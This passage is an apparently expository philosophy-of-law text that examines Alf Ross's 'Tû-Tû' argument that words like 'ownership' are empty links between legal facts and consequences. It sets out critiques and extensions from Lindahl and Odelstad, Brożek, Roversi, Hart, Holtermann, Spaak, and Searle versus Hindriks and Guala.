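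Ross ends the essay by warning that the concept of a right can lead lawyers into errors and dogmatic claims if they treat it as an independent "substance" rather than as merely a systematic unit in a set of rules. He refers readers to his 1946 book for the details.

A sale shows how the mistake might arise. A woman pays for a piano on Monday, and the shop is to deliver it on Friday. A legal system can leave the risk of fire with the shop until Friday and still protect the buyer from the shop's creditors from Monday. A lawyer who pictures ownership as something that passes from seller to buyer will instead look for the moment when it passed, and let that moment settle both who bears the loss if the piano burns and whether the shop's creditors can seize it. On Ross's view, when two people exchange the sentences that the law calls a contract of sale, they change how a judge will decide certain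 disputes but bring nothing into being. The judge need not use the same date for all of those disputes. Ross (1959), in *On Law and Justice*, again calls the right "a technical tool of presentation", and gives separate sections to typical and non-typical situations.

### Lindahl and Odelstad's joinings

Lindahl and Odelstad use algebra to say exactly what it means for a concept to join grounds to consequences. They begin with two sorts of conditions: descriptive ones, such as having bought a thing, and normative ones, such as being entitled to recover it. A joining is a pair with one condition of each sort, where the first implies the second under the rules of the system. (They leave out trivial pairs, in which the first condition can never hold or the second always does.)

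A joining ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂⟩ is at least as narrow as another joining ⟨*b*₁, *b*₂⟩ if *b*₁ implies *a*₁ and *a*₂ implies *b*₂. This means that the first joining's ground is at least as easy to satisfy and its consequence is at least as strong.

In a small legal system where people acquire things only by buying or inheriting them, and where either gives them both recovery and damages, one joining is ⟨bought, recovery⟩. The narrowest is ⟨bought or inherited, recovery and damages⟩, and all the others follow from it. "Ownership" corresponds to this narrowest joining, which links the weakest ground, implied by every other ground, to the strongest consequence, which implies all the others. When a system has only one narrowest joining, as here, Lindahl and Odelstad call that joining a coupling.

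Suppose that buyers can also complain to the seller about defects, while heirs cannot because they have no seller. This creates a second narrowest joining, ⟨bought, recovery and damages and complaint⟩, which covers fewer people but gives them more rights. Neither joining is narrower than the other. Because "owner" no longer captures everything that follows from buying something, lawyers also need the word "buyer".

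According to Lindahl and Odelstad, Ross and Wedberg both ignore consequences that are specific to one way of acquiring a thing. They give an example in which purchase, inheritance, occupation and specification (making a valuable thing out of worthless material) each have their own consequences. On plausible assumptions, these four concepts are enough to generate every joining in the system, and "ownership" is redundant. When Lindahl and Odelstad remove the four concepts and their special consequences, ownership is the only link left, and the system becomes "strikingly similar to Ross's scheme". How much the word simplifies the rules therefore depends on how far the law disregards how people acquired their things.

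The facts on the left of Ross's diagram are also already partly legal. Lindahl and Odelstad (2011), in *Stratification of normative systems with intermediaries*, describe a chain in which writing a contract is a ground for purchase, purchase for ownership, and ownership for the power to dispose of the thing. "Purchase", which Ross lists as a conditioning fact, is then an intermediate concept too. By his own reasoning it should be as empty as "ownership", and the facts at the start of the chain are only that two people spoke or signed a piece of paper. The arithmetic still works at each link, but Ross's diagram shows just one stage of a longer process.

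### Brożek on what Ross left out

Brożek thinks Ross greatly underrates intermediate concepts, and doubts that a legal system could work without any. One of his reasons is that they make rules more coherent. In his sense, a consistent set of rules is more coherent the more its rules combine in inferences and the harder it is to split the set without losing information. The tribe's four rules with "tû-tû" do well by both measures, while the three direct rules do badly, because no two of them combine in an inference and separating them loses no information. Brożek suggests that coherent rules are easier to understand, remember and apply, and he points to historical systems that dealt with cases one by one and worked badly.

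But coherence of this kind is easy to produce. Suppose a town has one rule, that anyone who drops litter must pay a fine. The council could replace it with two: anyone who drops litter is "blug", and anyone who is blug must pay a fine. The two rules combine in an inference, and separating them loses information, so the set is more coherent than before, but nobody would find it easier to understand. When "ownership" helps people learn the law, it is probably because many facts share many consequences, which was already Ross's point.

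Brożek's other reason is that intermediate concepts give guidance in new cases. Suppose a tribesman kills an animal that is not a totem. The tribe kills such animals only once a year, at a special ceremony, and they are the chief's only source of meat. Brożek says that without "tû-tû" the elders would have to devise a completely new rule. Because they have the concept, they can look at the rules on totem animals and on the chief's food, and will probably decide that the man must undergo purification.

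It is doubtful that the word guides them. The elders could compare the same two rules if both ended in "must undergo purification". The word alone does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the purpose of the taboo. If the taboo on the chief's food exists to make sure that he has enough to eat, it is a good reason to purify the man who killed the beast. If it exists to keep poisoners away from the chief's dish, it has little to do with the killer of the beast. The elders themselves might ask whether the killing released the dangerous force, but Ross would hardly accept that as guidance. The word "tû-tû" does help the elders find comparable cases. If they decide that the man is tû-tû, they also settle whether he may fight and hunt, which could be a convenience or a mistake.

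Brożek's more realistic example is intellectual property. A legislator who already has rules on the ownership of land and movable things can adapt them to inventions or songs, along with the justifications and legal knowledge that surround them. Ross doesn't mention this advantage. "Ownership" gives the legislator a useful list of questions about legal consequences, but to answer them the legislator has to consider what each consequence is for. An order to hand back a stolen piano returns it to someone who has lost it. A composer whose song has been copied still has the song, so the legislator needs a different remedy.

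Odelstad discusses "work of equal value", a concept whose grounds the law leaves open. The Swedish Equal Opportunities Act requires employers and employees to work against pay differences between women and men who do such work. It names criteria such as knowledge and skills, responsibility and effort, but gives no formula for weighing them when one job takes more knowledge and the other more responsibility. Odelstad says such cases call for interpretation based on the concept's role and function in the law. A court would then have to compare the two jobs with equal pay in mind, since equal pay is the purpose of the finding.

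## What the parable leaves of "must" and "because"

Lawyers use the word "ownership" both to state a legal conclusion and to give a reason for one. If someone asks why Anna owns a bicycle, one lawyer may answer that she bought it, and another that she can recover it from anyone who takes it. If someone then asks why she can recover it, both will answer that she owns it, so the second lawyer seems to be arguing in a circle.

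Ross raises this problem himself and thinks the circle is only apparent. He accepts all three explanations and fills in the missing part of each in brackets. Applied to Anna, they are:

1. Anna owns the bicycle because she bought it (and can therefore recover it).
2. Anna owns the bicycle because she can recover it (because she bought it).
3. Anna can recover the bicycle because she owns it (because she bought it).

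A circle would need two things that support each other. Ross holds that "ownership" names nothing, so there is nothing to stand in a causal or logical relation to Anna's power to recover the bicycle. All three sentences mean only that someone who has bought a thing can recover it. He treats three parallel sentences about N.N. and the purification norm the same way.

A simpler way out of the circle, though, is to distinguish evidence from explanation. Someone who says "it has rained, because the street is wet" is giving evidence of rain, while someone who says "the street is wet because it has rained" is explaining why it is wet. These two sentences don't form a circle, and they give us no reason to think rain is unreal. Sentence 2 can likewise give evidence that Anna is the owner, while sentence 3 explains what she can do. If so, the circle disappears whether or not "ownership" names anything,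 so its disappearance doesn't support Ross's view that the word is empty.

### Grounding and repeal

On the ordinary view, buying the bicycle makes Anna its owner, and being its owner gives her the power to recover it. Philosophers call this grounding, meaning that one fact holds in virtue of another. Roversi's *In defence of constitutive rules* (2021) distinguishes grounding from causation with the example of a father who promises his son a video game. The son's good marks helped cause the promise, but the father's saying "I promise" in the right circumstances grounds it.

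Grounding runs in only one direction. If Anna's ownership grounds her power to recover the bicycle, her power can't ground her ownership, so sentence 2 is false as an explanation, however good it is as evidence. Grounding is also transitive, so the purchase grounds the power to recover as well. On both Ross's view and the ordinary one, then, Anna can recover the bicycle because she bought it. The two views differ over whether there is a further fact between the purchase and the power.

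A repeal might show who is right. Suppose parliament decides that buying ivory will no longer make anyone its owner. Later buyers can't recover it from other people, get damages for harm to it, pledge it or leave it to a niece. Parliament mentioned none of these legal consequences of buying ivory, yet they all lapse together. On the ordinary view, they lapse because each depended on ownership.

The philosopher Brian Epstein, whose account Roversi discusses, separates the facts that ground a social fact from the facts that "anchor" it, which set up the rule about what grounds what. After the repeal, ivory buyers still hand over money and carry the ivory away, so the would-be grounds are all there. If the lawmaker's will anchors such rules, then parliament has changed the anchor.

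Ross can explain the repeal without appealing to a fact of ownership. The rule that buyers become owners was short for a list of rules about buyers, and parliament repealed the whole list at once. A second country that never had the word "ownership" might have enacted each of those rules separately. Its parliament would have to repeal them one by one, and if it forgot the rule about damages, ivory buyers would still get damages. Before the repeal, buyers in the two countries could do exactly the same things. It is hard to see why a fact of ownership would link the consequences only in the country whose statutes use the word, so they seem to have lapsed together there because of how the statutes were drafted.

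The concept of ownership can still help explain what judges do. After the repeal, a judge asks whether the ivory buyer is an owner, answers no, and dismisses every claim that depends on ownership. Ross can accept this explanation because it assumes only that the judge uses the word.

Roversi argues that words like "professor" do more than summarise rules. A student named Colasanti fails an exam in legal philosophy and needs a week or two of personal tuition. The professor refuses, having already done everything the university requires. Colasanti replies, "But you are a professor!" Roversi thinks this reply makes sense even though no existing rule supports it. Colasanti is appealing to what professors are for and asking for a new duty based on that purpose. If "professor" only summarised the existing rules, the professor could dismiss the reply as meaningless.

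A follower of Ross could answer that rules have purposes too, and that Colasanti is appealing to the purpose of the rules about professors. Roversi considers this answer and objects that we lose sight of the purpose if we separate the rules from the status. The rule that bishops move diagonally, for instance, makes full sense only within a game where each piece has its own role. That seems true of single rules, but Ross's diagram groups them, and a group of rules can have a purpose. Roversi does identify something the diagram leaves out, which is that lawyers may keep certain rules together because they serve a common purpose, and then use that purpose to decide which rules to add. Using a purpose this way goes beyond summarising the rules, but it requires nothing more than the rules, the people who follow them and what those people want from them.

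### The "must" that stays

"Must" is harder to remove than "owns". Take the loan again, with "is under an obligation" as the link:

1. If someone has borrowed money, that person is under an obligation.
2. If someone is under an obligation, that person must repay on the due date.

We can leave out the obligation and say that anyone who has borrowed money must repay on the due date. "Is under an obligation" can be dropped because it is a link like "tû-tû", but "must" stays because it is part of the conclusion, even though the two sound like they mean the same thing. Similarly, in the English that Roversi quotes, Ross's rule for buyers leaves out ownership but keeps the word "shall", providing that "judgment for recovery shall be given" to the purchaser.

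If Ross tried to remove the "must" as well by making the chain longer, he would only move it to someone else. Suppose we add that if a borrower who must repay fails to do so, a court must order payment. "Must repay" is then a link we can cut out, which leaves the rule that if someone has borrowed money and not repaid it, a court must order payment. The "must" has moved from the borrower to the court. If we add that the minister must dismiss a judge who refuses to give the order, we can move it on to the minister. The chain always ends in another "must", unless the last sentence describes what somebody will do, in which case it is a forecast and not a directive.

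Ross calls the tribe's final rule a meaningful directive. The parable does not show that "must" is empty, and he doesn't claim that it does. A moral realist, who believes that some duties are facts, could accept everything Ross shows about "tû-tû" and add that the final rule states one of those facts.

Ross rejected moral realism on other grounds. Spaak's *Ross on the Dualism of Reality and Validity* (2015) describes him as a non-cognitivist, someone who thinks moral judgments express feelings or attitudes and assert nothing, so they can be neither true nor false. In 1936 Ross wrote that a normative claim has no meaning apart from the psychological experience behind it, and in *On Law and Justice* he compared invoking justice to "banging on the table".

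This deals with people who use "must" to tell others what to do. But a textbook author who writes that borrowers must repay their loans under Danish law seems to be stating something true. Ross needs facts that could make such statements true. In the parable he supplies them in affairs 2, where he restates the idea that the norm applies to N.N. in terms of how the community will probably react if N.N. stays away from the ceremony. Nothing in the story justifies this restatement, which comes from Ross's general theory of law.

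Ross's restatement also fits poorly with how the tribe talks. Suppose the chief's brother eats the chief's food, and everyone knows that nobody will dare to act against him. An elder says that the brother must be purified, although nothing will happen to him if he isn't. The other villagers would probably understand this and agree. Under that restatement, the elder is contradicting himself, because the norm applies to the brother only if the community will probably react.

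### Hart and Ross on validity

In *On Law and Justice*, Ross puts the courts in the place of the villagers. Spaak (2009), in *Naturalism in Scandinavian and American Realism*, explains that Ross interprets a legal norm's validity as its social efficacy, and distinguishes two versions. On the psychological version, a norm is valid if popular legal consciousness accepts it. On the behaviourist version, it is valid if there are good enough grounds to assume that courts will base their decisions on it.

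Ross's example is section 28 of the Danish Bill of Exchange Act, under which a person who accepts a bill of exchange (a written order to pay) must pay it on the due day. For Ross, saying that section 28 is valid Danish law is a prediction. If someone brings a case in which the court finds that the facts named in the section exist, and the relevant circumstances haven't changed in the meantime, the section's directive to the judge will form part of the court's reasons. Because the prediction covers the reasons as well as the result, it would be wrong if a judge ordered payment only because the claimant had bribed him.

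Hart attacked this analysis in a 1959 review of the book. He objected that "this cannot be its meaning in the mouth of a judge", because a judge who calls a rule valid is recognising that it meets the accepted tests for belonging to the system, not predicting anyone's behaviour. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart developed this into the more general complaint that Ross could not distinguish a habit from a rule. An observer may predict equally well that people will go to the cinema on Saturday night and that men will take off their hats in church, but only the men in church are following a rule.

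Holtermann (2015), in *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge*, defends Ross by arguing that he was proposing what legal scholars should mean by "valid" if they want their statements to count as science. Ross never meant to describe how judges use the word, on this reading. In Danish, he generally used *gældende* for the scholar's sense and *gyldig* for the judge's, but the 1958 translation uses "valid" for both. It also omits "scientific" from a key sentence about the kind of assertions Ross was analysing.

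On Holtermann's reading, the scholar's sense depends on the judge's. Calling section 28 *gældende* roughly means that Danish judges consider it *gyldig*, which is why we can expect them to apply it. If that is right, Ross didn't overlook the judge's point of view, since his predictions rely on it.

This seems a good defence of *On Law and Justice*, but it helps "Tû-Tû" less. Affairs 2 is part of Ross's account of what "N.N. is tû-tû" refers to when ordinary tribesmen say it, and they are not doing legal science. Ross could say that semantic reference need not match what speakers have in mind. But he also says reference depends on the community's linguistic habits, and the elder who speaks of the chief's brother follows those habits without expecting any reaction.

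Holtermann and Spaak also disagree about what the judge is doing. Holtermann says that on Ross's view judges mistakenly believe the rule to be in some way true or correct, which would make them like the Noît-cif. Spaak thinks that for Ross a claim of validity expresses no belief at all, and he criticises the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen for reading Ross as saying that it expresses a mistaken one. On Spaak's reading, a judge who calls section 28 valid has made no mistake and is closer to the father who says "Shut the door". This reading fits Ross's non-cognitivism better, although the parable fits Holtermann's better.

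Ross's prediction involves another circle, because it mentions courts and legal rules determine who counts as a court. Ross made a similar objection to other theorists in 1946. They held that a norm is legal if it comes from a source of law, and that something is a source of law if a valid legal order recognises it. He compared this to looking into parallel mirrors. Spaak agrees that the circle arises, and reports that Neil MacCormick found a similar one in Hart's theory, where judges' practice identifies the law but legal rules identify the judges. Even if "valid" is an empty word, Ross's prediction still mentions courts, so he would need to identify them by observation, perhaps as the people whose orders the police carry out.

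Ross later gave up part of his analysis. *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part IV)* reproduces a 1966 letter from Ross to Eugenio Bulygin, an Argentine legal philosopher who had criticised his analysis. In it, Ross accepted Bulygin's analysis of statements about the efficacy of norms, which begin "if certain conditions…", and admitted, "Perhaps mistakenly, however, I assumed that such sentences are predictions." He blamed the lingering influence of logical empiricism and its verificationist view of meaning, and said his mistake was more one of logic than of legal analysis.

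Bueno Assalin reads the letter as a definitive break with logical empiricism, but the letter may concede less to Hart than that suggests. "This glass would break if someone dropped it" can be true even if nobody ever drops the glass, and it doesn't predict that the glass will break. Ross could likewise say that courts would apply section 28 if a case came up, without predicting that one will. This change corrects the logic of his account, but his statement is still about what courts would do, whereas Hart's judge is recognising a rule.

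Ross moved further in a 1969 article on constitutional amendment, where he derived a norm's validity from the higher norms that regulate its creation, up to a basic norm whose validity lawyers can only presume. In that article, at least, one "must" depends on another, and the last does not depend on a prediction.

### Status terms and institutional facts

The American philosopher John Searle's theory gives words like "owner" something to refer to. As Hindriks explains in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, the theory distinguishes two kinds of rules. Regulative rules govern things people could do anyway, as a rule of etiquette governs which hand holds the knife. Constitutive rules make new kinds of action possible, as the rules of football make it possible to score a touchdown. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of paper count as money in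 the United States. When people collectively accept such a rule, the paper acquires a status, which usually brings rights and duties. On this view it is a fact that Anna owns her bicycle, but the fact exists only because people accept the rules.

Ross doesn't mention constitutive rules in "Tû-Tû", but Roversi thinks the essay clearly attacks the idea behind them. Ross was not against the notion in general. According to Tusseau's *La théorie des normes de compétence d'Alf Ross* (2014), Ross analysed norms of competence, which give people legal powers, as constitutive rules before Searle did, and this did not contradict his realism.

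Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, argue that constitutive rules are regulative rules with an extra word. They imagine two people who both want to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If both stay away, each gets 1. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. They can avoid fights by letting whoever arrived first use the land. If each arrives first half the time, they average 1.5, and neither gains by breaking the pattern while the other keeps to it. Hindriks and Guala summarise the pattern in one rule: the first to occupy a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. They then introduce the word "property*", with a star because real property involves more than use, and split the rule in two:

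- If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is that person's property*.
- If a piece of land is a person's property*, that person has the right to use it.

Ross turns two rules into one by removing a word. Hindriks and Guala do the reverse, though they never mention him. Roversi points out the similarity, but also notes an important difference, which is that Hindriks and Guala think institutions are real. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they hold that a term introduced by a true theory names something, even if we could do without the term. On their view, "property" therefore names an institution, which would exist even if people had accepted only the single rule and had never invented the word. Ross concludes from much the same manoeuvre that "ownership" names nothing, so the manoeuvre alone can't settle whether such words name anything.

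Searle replied that the translation fails. The players' strategies are instructions to use the land if they came first and not to use it otherwise. But an owner has a right to use the land and may leave it idle. No right follows from the instructions, and Searle thinks Hindriks and Guala tacitly added one when they summarised the strategies as a rule.

This objection is serious for the step from the strategies to the single rule, but less so for the step from the single rule to the pair, which is the one that resembles Ross's. Someone can remove "property*" and be left with a "right", just as Ross removes "tû-tû" and is left with a "must".

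Hindriks and Guala could explain the right by appealing to the pattern of behaviour in which people keep off each other's land because they benefit from doing so. Searle doubts that this could ever be enough. He drives on the right-hand side of the road because everyone else does, but he would still be bound by his promises if most people broke theirs. Hindriks and Guala acknowledge that some philosophers think preferences and beliefs leave out the normative side of institutions, but say their argument about constitutive rules does not require them to take a side. Ross could also have avoided taking a side in his argument about "tû-tû" if he had described affairs 2 only as the valid norm applying to N.N., and not restated it as a probable reaction.
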